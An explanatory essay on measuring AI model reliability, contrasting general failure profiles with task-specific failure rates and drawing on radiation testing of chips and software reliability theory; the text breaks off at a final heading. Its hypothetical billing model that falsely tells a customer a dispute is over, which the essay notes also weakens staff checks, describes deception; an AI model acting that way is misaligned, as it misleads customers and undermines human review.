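# Measuring an AI model's general reliability and its failure rate at a particular task

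## What a general failure profile is and what a task failure rate is

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, take in text and produce text, and the same model may answer customers' letters at one company and write software at another. All AI models make mistakes. People who test a model usually want either a general failure profile, which describes how the model tends to fail and is made before anyone has chosen a use for it, or a task failure rate, which measures how often it fails at one particular job.

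Engineers who test electronic chips for radiation damage keep these two measurements separate. They measure a chip's sensitivity once, then combine the result with facts about the program the chip will run. Doing the same for AI models would save a lot of work, but it is uncertain whether this is possible, because a language model's behaviour depends so much on the words and documents that surround a request.

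### The terms

Two firms might use the same model to answer customers' billing questions. Firm 1 passes every message to the model. Firm 2 has its staff answer most of the easy messages and passes the remaining messages to the model.

A *failure* is an output or action that does not meet the stated requirement, as judged by a fixed grading procedure. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) considers a billing service of this sort and counts materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account information, and a false report that a dispute is over as serious failures. Such a false report deceives the customer, so the term covers undesired behaviour as well as ordinary error. Zhao also distinguishes a failure from the judgement about it. A grader can miss a failure or mark a good answer as bad, so a measured rate includes the grader's mistakes as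 well as the model's.

A *failure profile* describes how likely a model is to fail, and how it fails, in each of many kinds of situation. A *task failure rate* is the share of runs that fail in one application, with its own inputs, prompts and tools. A run here is one conversation, which starts with the customer's question and ends when the customer gets an answer, is handed over to a person or gives up.

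The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in real use. Our two firms have different operational profiles, though they bought the same model for the same job. A *test set* is a fixed collection of inputs with a way to grade the outputs, and a *benchmark* is a public test set that people use to compare models. A *stress test* puts the model under conditions that make failure more likely than in normal use. This reveals failures quickly, but it also makes the failure rate in a stress test a poor guide to the rate in ordinary work.

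The *prompt* is the text that asks the model to do something. *Context* is everything the model receives besides the prompt, including the firm's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation, documents and tool results. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. An *agent* is a model that takes actions by itself within a scaffold.

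Even for a single fixed input, failure is a matter of probability, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reports tests in which agents based on 14 models attempted each task five times. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt under identical conditions, and outcome consistency scores ranged from 30% to 75%.

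Reliability, which roughly means working without failure for a stated amount of use under stated conditions, differs from capability, safety and security. Capability is what a model can do, and testers commonly report it as an average score on a benchmark. Safety concerns harm. As Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, a system that fails often but harmlessly is safe and unreliable, while a reliable system can be unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic. Harm can also occur without any technical failure, through misuse or behaviour that the designers intended, as *R-BED* (2026) allows. Security concerns opponents who pick inputs to cause trouble and have no reason to follow the operational profile.

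### One model at two firms

Suppose the model fails in 0.2% of routine cases, 2% of unusual cases and 20% of hard cases. Those three numbers are a very small failure profile. To get a firm's task failure rate, multiply each number by the share of that firm's cases to which it applies, and add up:

task failure rate = (share of routine cases × 0.2%) + (share of unusual cases × 2%) + (share of hard cases × 20%)

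| Kind of case | Model's failure rate | Share at Firm 1 | Adds to Firm 1's rate | Share at Firm 2 | Adds to Firm 2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Unusual | 2% | 9% | 0.18% | 40% | 0.80% |
| Hard | 20% | 1% | 0.20% | 30% | 6.00% |
| All cases | | 100% | 0.56% | 100% | 6.86% |

The failure profile is the same for both firms, but Firm 2's failure rate is about twelve times Firm 1's. In 10,000 conversations, Firm 1 would see about 56 failures and Firm 2 about 686.

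Hard cases make up 1% of Firm 1's messages but cause more than a third of its failures, so Firm 1 has to know their share fairly precisely. If hard cases were actually 2% of messages and routine ones 89%, the same model's failure rate would be 0.76%, about a third higher.

A benchmark with equal numbers of the three kinds would give a failure rate of 7.4%, which is neither firm's rate. It might also mislead them about which model to buy. A second model that fails in 0.1% of routine cases, 1% of unusual ones and 25% of hard ones would look worse on this benchmark, at 8.7%. Firm 2 would have a higher failure rate with it (7.93%), but Firm 1 would have a lower one (0.43%) and should switch.

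Real models show gaps of this size between kinds of task. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's tasks resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, the failure rate would be about 13%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 41%. In the evaluation, the researchers changed only the assumed mix of tasks, and the estimated reliability changed substantially. Their mixes were invented, as are the two above, so the example shows that the mix can matter a great deal but not how much real users' mixes differ.

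### What the sum assumes

The weighted sum is exact when it uses a firm's own failure rate for each kind of case. Applying rates measured elsewhere assumes that they stay the same. Firm 2's figure of 6.86%, for example, assumes that the model's failure rates there are still 0.2%, 2% and 20%.

A category's failure rate can change even if the model handles every individual message exactly as before. Suppose the hard cases are either questions about contract terms, where the model fails 5% of the time, or disputes about past payments, where it fails 35% of the time. A developer who tests equal numbers of both will report 20%. But Firm 2's staff are good at contracts and pass on only the payment disputes, so the model's failure rate there is 35% on hard cases and 11.36% overall. Finer categories would fix this, but each new category needs its own share in the operational profile and enough test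 cases to estimate its failure rate.

Context is a deeper problem because it can change how the model responds to the same message. If Firm 2 gave the model access to payment records, the failure rate on hard cases might drop to 5%, and the overall rate to 2.36%. A confusing system prompt could raise the overall rate instead. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), a position paper that draws on its authors' experience of testing AI products, lists a product's instructions, interfaces, tools, access controls, safeguards and users among the factors that determine whether evidence about a model applies to the product. A product can also introduce failures that nobody looked for in the model, such as an unauthorised transaction. The two-firm table has no row for such a failure, so reweighting the existing rows can't account for it.

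*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) makes a related argument about alignment, which is roughly whether a model behaves as people intend. Long conversations can produce behaviour that does not appear in tests of single responses, and use in a workplace with its own policies and oversight can produce more. The paper still treats the model's own properties as worth measuring, but objects to drawing conclusions about the deployed system from them alone.

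The two firms may also define failure differently. Firm 1 might accept the model declining to answer and handing the customer to a person. The same reply is useless to Firm 2, whose staff have already passed the case on. A model that often declines would then have a low failure rate at Firm 1 and a high one at Firm 2, even with identical outputs. This difficulty is the easiest to deal with, provided the profile records declined answers separately from wrong ones.

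A model can't be tested without context, because every test supplies some prompt and some settings. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that isolating the core model will become less and less practical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work inside and the parts may not be separable. But testing the whole system can change what a test measures. If the system includes a search engine, a question meant to test the model's memory tests its ability to search instead. A published failure profile therefore always describes a model in a particular set-up, and the sum assumes that the set-up matters little or that its effect can be corrected for. Fixed test sets, stress tests, controlled changes of prompt and records from deployed systems all provide evidence on whether that is true.

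### Who needs which measurement

A developer that releases a general model cannot calculate a task failure rate because it does not know which tasks the model will be used for. It can provide a failure profile and leave the weighting to others. How broad the profile should be depends on who needs it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of a vendor who cares about every domain, a programmer who cares about coding, and a Python developer who cares about coding in Python.

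A buyer knows its one use for the model and can test that use directly by running the model on a sample of its own messages and counting the failures. Rabanser and colleagues advise firms that deploy agents to build evaluations for their own context and data, even if they also consult general measures. The US standards institute NIST takes a similar approach in its draft method for building customised assessments, announced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

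The buyer's test has to end in a decision, and Zhao illustrates one with made-up numbers. A firm will accept the billing service only if it can be 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. The test gives an estimate of 1.8%, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the firm can't accept the service on this evidence. The service may well be good enough, but the firm hasn't tested it enough to know.

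Direct testing takes a lot of work when failures are rare. Firm 1 would have to grade about 10,000 ordinary messages to see 100 hard cases and perhaps 20 failures among them. The developer can test hard cases in bulk, so a trustworthy general failure profile from the developer would spare Firm 1 much of that work. It would also let Firm 1 compare several models before paying for a trial of any. These benefits last only as long as the developer's failure rate for hard cases holds at Firm 1.

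### Models and systems in EU law

A regulator may have to judge both a model and its uses, and the EU AI Act sets separate duties for each. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into a variety of downstream systems, according to the text reproduced by the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge. Some of these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, broadly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them by standardised protocols and conduct adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission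 has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The duties for AI systems depend on how the system is used. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and its instructions for use to declare that level of accuracy and the metrics behind it. The European Commission's *Recital 74* explains that the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose. The requirement is close to asking for a task failure rate, but it does not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Neither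 article gives a method for deriving a system's declared accuracy from an evaluation of the model it is built on.

Under the amending law, the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models. It also oversees the systems built on them when the same company or corporate group makes both, with exceptions for certain sectors. Firms 1 and 2 are independent of their model's developer, so the Commission would supervise the model and national authorities would supervise what the firms built.

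All this assumes that we can tell a model from the system built around it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed research papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent definition of either term. They propose defining a model as trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Courts already have to make this distinction. In a Chinese case the paper discusses, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than the underlying model because it found that components of their system had elicited the material.

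## How hardware engineers separate a device's sensitivity from an application's failure rate

Engineers who build electronics for satellites, aircraft and particle accelerators also have to work out how much a component and the system around it each contribute to failures. Fast particles strike their chips and occasionally change a stored bit. The chip and its surroundings determine how often this happens, and the program determines whether the change does any harm.

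### Measuring a chip in a particle beam

A particle that strikes a chip releases electric charge in the silicon. If a memory cell collects enough of this charge, its stored value flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Engineers call this an *upset*. The cell still works, and it will hold the right value again as soon as the program writes to it. At ground level, many upsets come from neutrons that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere.

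Natural upsets are too rare to count on a single chip, so engineers take the chip to an accelerator. Berg (2012), in *Field Programmable Gate Array (FPGA) Single Event Effect (SEE) Radiation Testing*, describes how a NASA group tests FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. The engineers load a test circuit onto the chip, often in many copies so that errors add up faster. They connect the chip to a tester that supplies inputs and records outputs, and then switch on the beam. Afterwards they divide the number of errors by the *fluence*, which is the number of particles that crossed each square centimetre. The result is the *cross section*:

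cross section = number of errors ÷ particles per cm²

A cross section has the unit of an area, and we can picture it as the size of the target that a particle must hit to cause an error. Berg's rule of thumb is to collect at least 100 errors when measuring it, which leaves a statistical uncertainty of about 10%. Each cross section applies to one type of particle at one energy. For heavy ions, Berg advises measuring it for at least five different rates at which the particle loses energy in the chip.

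Suppose a memory chip holds 10⁸ bits, or about 12 megabytes, and engineers count 1,000 upsets after a fluence of 10⁹ particles per cm². The chip's cross section is 1,000 ÷ 10⁹ = 10⁻⁶ cm², which is 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit. To find how often upsets will occur in a particular place, the engineers multiply by the number of particles that arrive there. Quinn, Robinson and colleagues, in *Using Benchmarks for Radiation Testing of Microprocessors and FPGAs*, use a figure of 13 neutrons per cm² per hour for New York City. That gives the raw upset rate:

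10⁸ bits × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit × 13 particles per cm² per hour = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ upsets per hour

This is 13,000 upsets per billion hours, or one about every nine years. Counting 1,000 of them without a beam would take nearly 9,000 years. In Denver, at an altitude of 1.5 km, the neutron flux is three to five times higher than at sea level. An engineer can calculate the rate there by changing only the flux in the multiplication.

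### From upsets to failures

Many upsets never affect a program's output. The architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) is the probability that a fault in a given part of the chip will do so, and engineers use it to convert one rate into the other:

error rate = raw error rate × AVF

For the memory chip in New York, the results are:

| AVF | Failures per billion hours | Average time between failures |
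|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13,000 | 9 years |
| 30% | 3,900 | 29 years |
| 10% | 1,300 | 88 years |

Engineers can compute an AVF by working out which bits the program needs to produce the right output, and for how long. If a memory cell holds a needed value during one million of the program's ten million clock cycles, its AVF is 10%. The AVF of a larger structure is the average of its cells' AVFs.

A branch predictor guesses which instruction will come next so that the processor can start on it early. An upset there can cause a wrong guess, which slows the program but does not change its result, so the branch predictor's AVF is 0%. The program counter holds the address of the next instruction. An upset there almost certainly makes the processor run the wrong instructions, so the program counter's AVF is close to 100%. Most other structures hold needed values only some of the time. At other times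 they may be idle, hold a result that no later instruction reads, or work on wrongly guessed instructions that the processor will discard. Engineers count every bit as needed unless they can prove otherwise, so the computed AVF is an upper limit.

This can all be done in a simulator, without a beam. The engineers who introduced the AVF in 2003 simulated a processor similar to Intel's Itanium 2 running a standard set of programs. For the queue where instructions wait, the AVF averaged 28% but ranged from 14% to 47% depending on the program. An AVF is therefore specific to both a structure and a program. It also depends on what counts as output. If a programmer runs the same program under a debugger and inspects its variables, those variables become outputs too, so errors in more bits matter.

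### Tests of bare chips and of running programs

If the rule is right, a chip in the beam should show fewer errors when it runs a real program than when its bare memory cells are tested. Hansen, Hillman and colleagues report this comparison for the SCS750, a board computer on the European Space Agency's Gaia satellite. In the static test, the processor repeated a one-word instruction for the whole exposure, and the engineers then counted the register bits that had changed. In the dynamic test, the processor ran Dhrystone, an old benchmark program, and the engineers compared its results with those of processors outside the beam. The dynamic cross section was lower because the bits the program used were not always vulnerable.

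The SCS750 has three processors that run the same program, and a circuit compares their outputs and rejects any output that differs from the other two. When the engineers irradiated all three processors together, the results matched what they had calculated from tests of single processors. The upset rate they predicted for space was about double the rate that the satellite recorded, both for the processors and for the memory. That is fairly good, given that they had used the particle environment of a different orbit and made some deliberately cautious modelling choices.

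The program can make a much larger difference than this. Quinn and colleagues ran several programs on one small Texas Instruments microcontroller in a neutron beam. When the results were converted to New York conditions, a sorting program had about 25 failures per billion hours and a matrix multiplication about 1. The 95% confidence intervals, 16 to 38 and 0 to 4, do not overlap, so no single failure rate for the chip could have been accurate for both programs.

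Calculating a failure rate from measurements of a chip's parts gets harder as chips get more complicated. Berg notes that engineers usually test simpler circuits in the beam and extrapolate to the mission's final design. Scialdone, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *FPGA Qualification and Failure Rate Estimation Methodology for LHC Environments Using Benchmarks*, found this unsatisfactory at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which needs FPGAs for its Large Hadron Collider. The usual method there is to measure the cross section of each kind of element on the chip, such as its registers and arithmetic units. This method yields a lot of information about the elements but no failure rate for a circuit built from them.

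The engineers instead used a benchmark circuit called B13, a small public design with 339 logic gates that was originally an interface for a weather sensor. They put many copies of it on each of four FPGAs, exposed them to protons and compared the copies' outputs with correct ones. On one of the chips, the PolarFire, single copies sometimes failed alone, but more often many failed at once. These mass failures occurred at a different rate than in the element tests. Under slow neutrons, they appeared in the element tests but not in the benchmark test. For another chip, the NG-Medium, the manufacturer's software supplied a count of the critical configuration bits, but the count was inaccurate and the engineers could not reproduce the measured failure rate from it.

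Scialdone and colleagues then multiplied each benchmark cross section by the fluence that CERN expects in different parts of the collider. Slow neutrons would cause 42% of the PolarFire's failures in one part of the tunnel and 81% in a heavily shielded area. The PolarFire suits the tunnel, where accumulated radiation would wear out two older chips sooner, but the older chips are the better choice in the shielded areas because slow neutrons don't upset them.

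The method gives B13's failure rate, which an engineer can use before the application exists. In that sense the rate is independent of the application, as the authors describe it, but it will be a good estimate for another circuit only if that circuit and B13 mask upsets to a similar degree. B13 consists mainly of control logic that steps through a fixed set of states, which is common in real designs, and the authors plan to add other benchmarks.

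Even with a fixed program, the result depends on how the engineers run the test. In *Updates on Testing Microprocessors Effectively*, Quinn, Gnawali and Tragoudas (2021) examined whether input values affect how sensitive software is, a question earlier benchmark work had left open. They found that inputs can mask errors, in extreme cases completely, and that the method of checking for errors can raise a program's measured cross section tenfold. A laboratory that used different checkers on two chips could therefore report a tenfold difference that came only from the checkers. Changing the grader could similarly change an AI model's measured failure rate.

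### When multiplying and adding goes wrong

Multiplying the raw upset rate by an AVF assumes that the program is equally likely to fail at any point in its run. Li (2008), in *Soft Error Modeling and Analysis for Microprocessors*, worked out when this assumption is safe. Suppose a server is busy for twelve hours and then idle for twelve, so its AVF is 50%. If raw upsets arrive once a year on average, half of them fall in idle hours and cause no failures. The server therefore runs for two years on average before it fails, as multiplying by the AVF predicts.

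Now suppose that upsets arrive once an hour and the server starts at the beginning of its busy period. The first upset will almost certainly come during busy hours, so the server lasts about one hour, but the rule still predicts two. Li proved that the rule becomes exact as the raw error rate multiplied by the length of the program's cycle approaches zero. This means the average time between upsets has to be much longer than the time the program takes to go through all its phases.

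Real systems mostly meet this condition. In Li's simulations of short benchmark programs, the rule's error in the average time to failure was below 0.5% at every chip size and radiation level. The error reached 90% for workloads with daily or weekly cycles on components with very high raw upset rates. The rule could overestimate or underestimate that time, so an engineer can't assume its estimate is conservative.

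Engineers estimate the failure rate of a whole system by adding up the rates of its components, which is a further approximation. It assumes that each component fails at a constant rate, independently of the others. Processors that are all busy by day and idle by night don't meet this assumption, because they are vulnerable at the same hours. For a cluster of 5,000 processors on this schedule, each with 12.5 megabytes of memory, Li found an error of 11% at ordinary ground-level upset rates. The error was 50% for 50,000 processors.

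### Bit flips in neural networks

Engineers can also test an AI model by putting the chip it runs on in a radiation beam. Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages*, did this with two models that classify photographs. Testing each image in a standard set of 50,000 for an hour would have taken 5.7 years, so they used four batches instead. One contained the 32 images for which the model's confidence was highest, one contained the 32 for which it was lowest, and two were random. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely answers. They counted a fault as critical if it changed the model's answer.

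The choice of images changed the failure rate by up to a factor of ten, even with the same models on the same type of graphics processor. For one low-confidence image, the model barely favored one label among ambulance, old car and fire engine, and a small disturbance is enough to change such an answer. The researchers picked the two extreme batches to mark the limits, so the failure rate for an ordinary mixture of images should fall between them. Still, an AVF for "this model on this chip" is incomplete without a description of the images.

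The effect of faults on language models also depends on the task. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, used software to inject more than 13 million faults, one per run, each flipping one or two bits. Average performance changed by only 0.04% on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test set about common misconceptions, but fell by 3.85% on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. In a multiple-choice question, the right option usually keeps the highest score even if a fault shifts all the scores a little. A mathematics solution takes several steps, and in one run a fault changed a plus to a minus in the second step, which made the final answer wrong.

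These experiments still fit the hardware method, because cosmic rays strike a graphics processor equally often whether it is working on mathematics or multiple-choice questions. The raw upset rate therefore stays the same, though the engineer needs a separate vulnerability factor for each kind of input.

### What a language model lacks

The separation works in hardware because upsets come from outside the program, at a rate the program does not affect, and because engineers can calculate the masking without repeating the beam test. A language model's ordinary failures do not meet these conditions by default.

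Suppose the billing model at Firm 2 wrongly tells a customer that a dispute is over. Every chip may have worked perfectly, but the model's trained parameters turned the customer's message and the firm's instructions and documents into a false statement. Because the input triggered the failure, the model may well make the same mistake if the firm runs that input again, whereas a cosmic ray is very unlikely to strike the same bit twice.

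Someone testing a model also has no external particle count to divide by. Fluence counts particles that exist independently of the chip, and protons of the same energy are interchangeable. A tester can divide a model's failures by the number of requests, but requests are not interchangeable, as the gap between Firm 1's and Firm 2's failure rates showed. Dividing by the number of words has the same drawback.

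The random choice of words resembles the particle beam in that the random numbers come from outside the model and don't depend on the task. But they only select among the model's possible next words, and the probabilities of those words depend on the entire input. Nearly every draw leads to a correct answer on an easy question, while most may lead to a wrong answer on a hard one. So the rate of random draws is trivial to count, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the rate of failures.

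A model's failure rate also depends on the application, because the context that a firm supplies can change it. Controlled experiments with prompts can measure the size of that change. In hardware, the particle that causes a fault is separate from the program, but the text that triggers a language model's failure is also part of what programs the model.

The comparison holds up best for masking. In a system built on a model, an automatic check or a human reviewer can catch some of the model's errors before they do harm. If a model gives 100 wrong answers in 10,000 conversations and a check catches 80 of them, 20 failures remain, and the share of errors that gets through (20%) is a kind of vulnerability factor. A firm could estimate this share by planting known errors and counting how many the check misses, much as engineers inject faults into a simulated chip.

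However, the average share of needed bits gives the right factor for a chip because particles strike it at random places, and a model's errors are not scattered at random. A check that compares amounts with payment records will catch wrong amounts and miss wrong statements about contracts. If a firm's customers mostly ask about contracts, far more than 20% of the errors will get past the check. Deception makes this worse, because a false report that a dispute is over also gives the staff less reason to open the file. The firm would have to measure its check against the errors the model makes in that application, which would involve much of the work of testing the application directly.

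The way engineers deal with different particles is more closely similar. A chip has a different cross section at each energy, and engineers weight these values by the mix of particles where the chip will operate. This is the same sum that produced two task failure rates from one failure profile for Firms 1 and 2. The cross sections correspond to the failure profile, and the mix of particles corresponds to the operational profile.

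Hardware engineers have the advantage of a physical scale. Hansen and colleagues describe each component's sensitivity to heavy ions with a smooth curve that has only four parameters, so they can read off the cross section for an ion that nobody has tested. Prompts have no such agreed scale. A tester who knows a model's failure rates on contract questions and payment disputes can't interpolate between them to find its rate on tax questions. If testers could derive a scale of difficulty from test-set results, and it held across applications, they could use much of the hardware method.

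Without such a scale, AI developers can copy CERN's approach more easily than the multiplication rule. When measurements of the parts did not add up to a circuit's failure rate, CERN's engineers tested a circuit that resembled their applications. An AI developer can likewise test a model, in a typical scaffold, on tasks that resemble its customers' work, and state what kind of work the tasks represent. Each customer then has to judge how closely its own application matches the test.

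A language model's failure is more like a software bug than an upset. A bug is in the program from the start but has no effect until a particular input triggers it, so how often it causes a failure depends on how often users supply that input.

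## What the theory of software reliability allows

Software does not wear out, but a faulty program can fail even without a particle strike, because it answers some inputs wrongly. Its surroundings supply inputs in an unpredictable order, so its failures arrive at random and engineers can estimate their rate. In one sense the program itself has no reliability to measure, as the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), because it is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification.

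Bugs differ enormously in how often inputs trigger them. Butler and Finelli reproduce data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time. One program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed, 11% with two, 0.26% with three and 0.08% with six. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites records of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

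### Why users of one program see different failure rates

*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) divides a program's operation into runs, each of which turns a set of inputs into outputs. It treats the inputs of each run as a random draw from the program's operational profile. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) gives a systematic way to work out a profile and to divide development effort according to use.

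Musa (1999) gives part of the profile of a telephone service, in which fax calls make up 15% of the work. Suppose a bug makes the service lose 2% of fax calls and has no other effect. For users with this profile, the failure rate is 15% × 2% = 0.3%. With the same code, an office that gets 60% of its calls by fax has a failure rate of 1.2%, and an office without a fax machine never sees a failure.

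So testers who want to know the failure rate in use should pick test cases in the same proportions as the profile. Musa and Ackerman give an example in which programmers are still fixing bugs, and the system has failed 98 times in 11 hours of processor time. A statistical model fitted to the times between failures estimates the current rate at 0.85 failures per hour, with 95% confidence that it is below 1.47. The target is 0.05 failures per hour, which the model predicts the system will reach after 2 to 10 more hours of testing and fixing.

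The testers in this example skipped many repeated cases to save time, so failures were about twice as frequent in testing as they would be in use. Musa and Ackerman therefore halve the measured rate to predict the rate in use. Engineers were already using test results to predict failure rates in use in the 1980s, but the conversion factor here was specific to one project and one way of choosing tests.

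### The probability of n tasks without a failure

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues bring this theory to language models with a method they call HIP-LLM, short for Hierarchical Imprecise Probability for Large Language Models. They define a model's reliability as the probability that it gets through the next n tasks without a single failure when the tasks come from the operational profile π:

R(n, π) = probability that n tasks in a row from π all succeed

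A task can be a whole conversation with a single goal, like the runs at Firms 1 and 2. If every task fails with probability p, whatever happened in the tasks before it, then

R(n, π) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The task failure rate is the special case 1 − R(1, π). For the two firms, whose failure rates were 0.56% and 6.86%, the formula gives:

| | Failure rate | No failure in 10 conversations | No failure in 100 conversations |
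|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 0.56% | 95% | 57% |
| Firm 2 | 6.86% | 49% | 0.08% |

In practice nobody knows p exactly, and this uncertainty changes the chance of completing a run of tasks without failure. Suppose a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. The average rate is 1%, and a rate of exactly 1% would give a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without failure. But the chance is 100% if the rate is 0% and 13% if the rate is 2%, which averages to 57%. HIP-LLM allows for this uncertainty by averaging over all the values of p that fit the evidence, instead of putting a single estimate into the formula.

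### Dividing the inputs into cells

An engineer can calculate p for a new profile with the same weighted sum as for the two firms, after dividing the inputs into groups. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) did this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs such as photographs into categories. They divided the space of possible inputs into many small cells and treated each cell as a group.

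The cells have to be small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct label. Earlier research on image test sets found that pictures with different correct labels always differ by at least some minimum amount, so a cell smaller than that minimum meets this requirement. A tester can then generate random inputs inside the cell and grade them all against one known answer.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on a toy problem in which each input is a point in a square and belongs to one of two classes. They divide the square into 250 × 250 cells, estimate each cell's share of use from the density of the available data, and sample points in each cell to estimate its failure rate. If a cell contains data from both classes, they cautiously assume that the classifier always fails there. If it contains no data, they treat the classifier's majority answer as correct, which is safe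 only if the classifier does better than guessing in that cell. They also calculate the uncertainty in each share and rate, which lets them put an upper confidence bound on the overall failure rate.

The method quickly becomes impractical as inputs gain dimensions. With 250 divisions per dimension, a square needs 62,500 cells, but a ten-dimensional input would need about 10²⁴. A small photograph has thousands of dimensions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that developers often collect equal amounts of data for each category, so the data do not reflect real use.

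Adding the word "not" to a question can reverse its answer, so there is no obvious distance within which two text prompts are sure to have the same correct answer. Musa and Ackerman note a similar problem in ordinary programs, where an input that works and one that fails may differ by a single bit out of thousands.

### Domains, subdomains and prior beliefs

HIP-LLM replaces the tiny cells with named categories of task. It divides tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++ within coding. The assessor tests the model in each subdomain and counts the successes. A domain's success rate is the sum of its subdomains' rates, weighted by how often users need each one. The whole model's rate is a weighted sum of the domains' rates.

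This is manageable because there may be only a handful of categories. But it removes any reason to think that the inputs within a category are alike, and the hard billing cases showed how much their differences can matter.

The subdomains in a domain also inform each other. If a model does well at Python, an assessor has some reason to expect that it will do well at C++. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues express this with two numbers for each domain: an expected success rate μ, and a strength ν that works like a number of earlier tests. For given values of μ and ν, the best estimate for a subdomain is

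(successes + μν) ÷ (tests + ν)

If μ is 80%, ν is 30, and the model succeeds in 45 of 60 new tests, the estimate is (45 + 24) ÷ 90, or about 77%. This is between the 75% observed in the new tests and the 80% the assessor expected. The more new tests there are, the less the expectation affects the estimate. The full method infers μ and ν instead of fixing them, starting from the assessor's beliefs about them and using the results of all the subdomains in the domain. It treats separate domains as independent, so success at coding does not affect the estimate for law.

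Assessors rarely have beliefs precise enough to choose one starting point, so HIP-LLM lets them use a range. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of someone who expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, and whose belief counts as much as 30 to 100 earlier tests. If we apply that range directly to the formula above, 45 successes in 60 tests give an estimate between 77% and 84%. With 450 successes in 600, the range shrinks to between 75% and 77%. A wide range means that the estimate depends more on the assessor's opinion than on the tests.

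### What the experiments found

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on four models released in 2024 and 2025, using two test sets for coding and two for reading comprehension. They had no records of real use, so they set the weights by the sizes of the test sets, which gave reading comprehension 85% of the weight. They say these weights are a stand-in and would not suit a real deployment.

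Changing the weights given to the test sets affected some models much more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 90% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and 84% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice questions from high-school reading tests. Moving RACE-H from 10% of the work to 90% would raise its failure rate only from 11% to 15%. The same change raises GPT-4o's from 13% to 41%, as in the earlier example of the two imagined users. A developer could therefore publish one failure rate for Sonnet 4.5 on reading comprehension without misleading many users, at least if their work resembles these two test sets. GPT-4o would need a separate failure rate for each set.

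However, the paper's results for GPT-4o are inconsistent. The table of accuracies gives it 55% on RACE-H, far below the other three models' 82% to 86%, but the discussion of the plotted results ranks it second on the same test set. The discussion also gives all four models an 80% to 87% chance of completing one task, but the accuracies in the table and the weights in the paper would give GPT-4o about 68%. This inconsistency leaves the ranking of the models uncertain but doesn't affect the general point about weights.

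Even a success rate of 80% to 87% gives only an 11% to 25% chance of ten successes in a row.

The paper also tests the method on a simulated system with a known success rate of 58.6%. In the smaller simulation, a simple method without any hierarchy gave 57.3% with weights based on the sizes of the test sets and 57.8% with the true operational profile. Correct weights helped, but all the estimates were close, and the differences between them were smaller than their margins of error. HIP-LLM gave ranges around similar values. For the larger simulation, two of the three ranges reported for HIP-LLM's median estimate lie wholly below the matching 90% intervals. That is impossible, so the table must contain a mistake. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that the more elaborate method is more accurate, though HIP-LLM still has the advantage of showing how much the prior matters.

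A smaller experiment supports the comparison between models and buggy software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of 257 Python tasks on its first attempt and 49.4% within three attempts. If each attempt at each task had an independent 47% chance of success, the model would have solved about 85% within three attempts. So it mostly failed at the same tasks each time, as a program with a bug would, although a setting that allowed little randomness in its answers could have had the same effect.

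### Tasks that depend on one another

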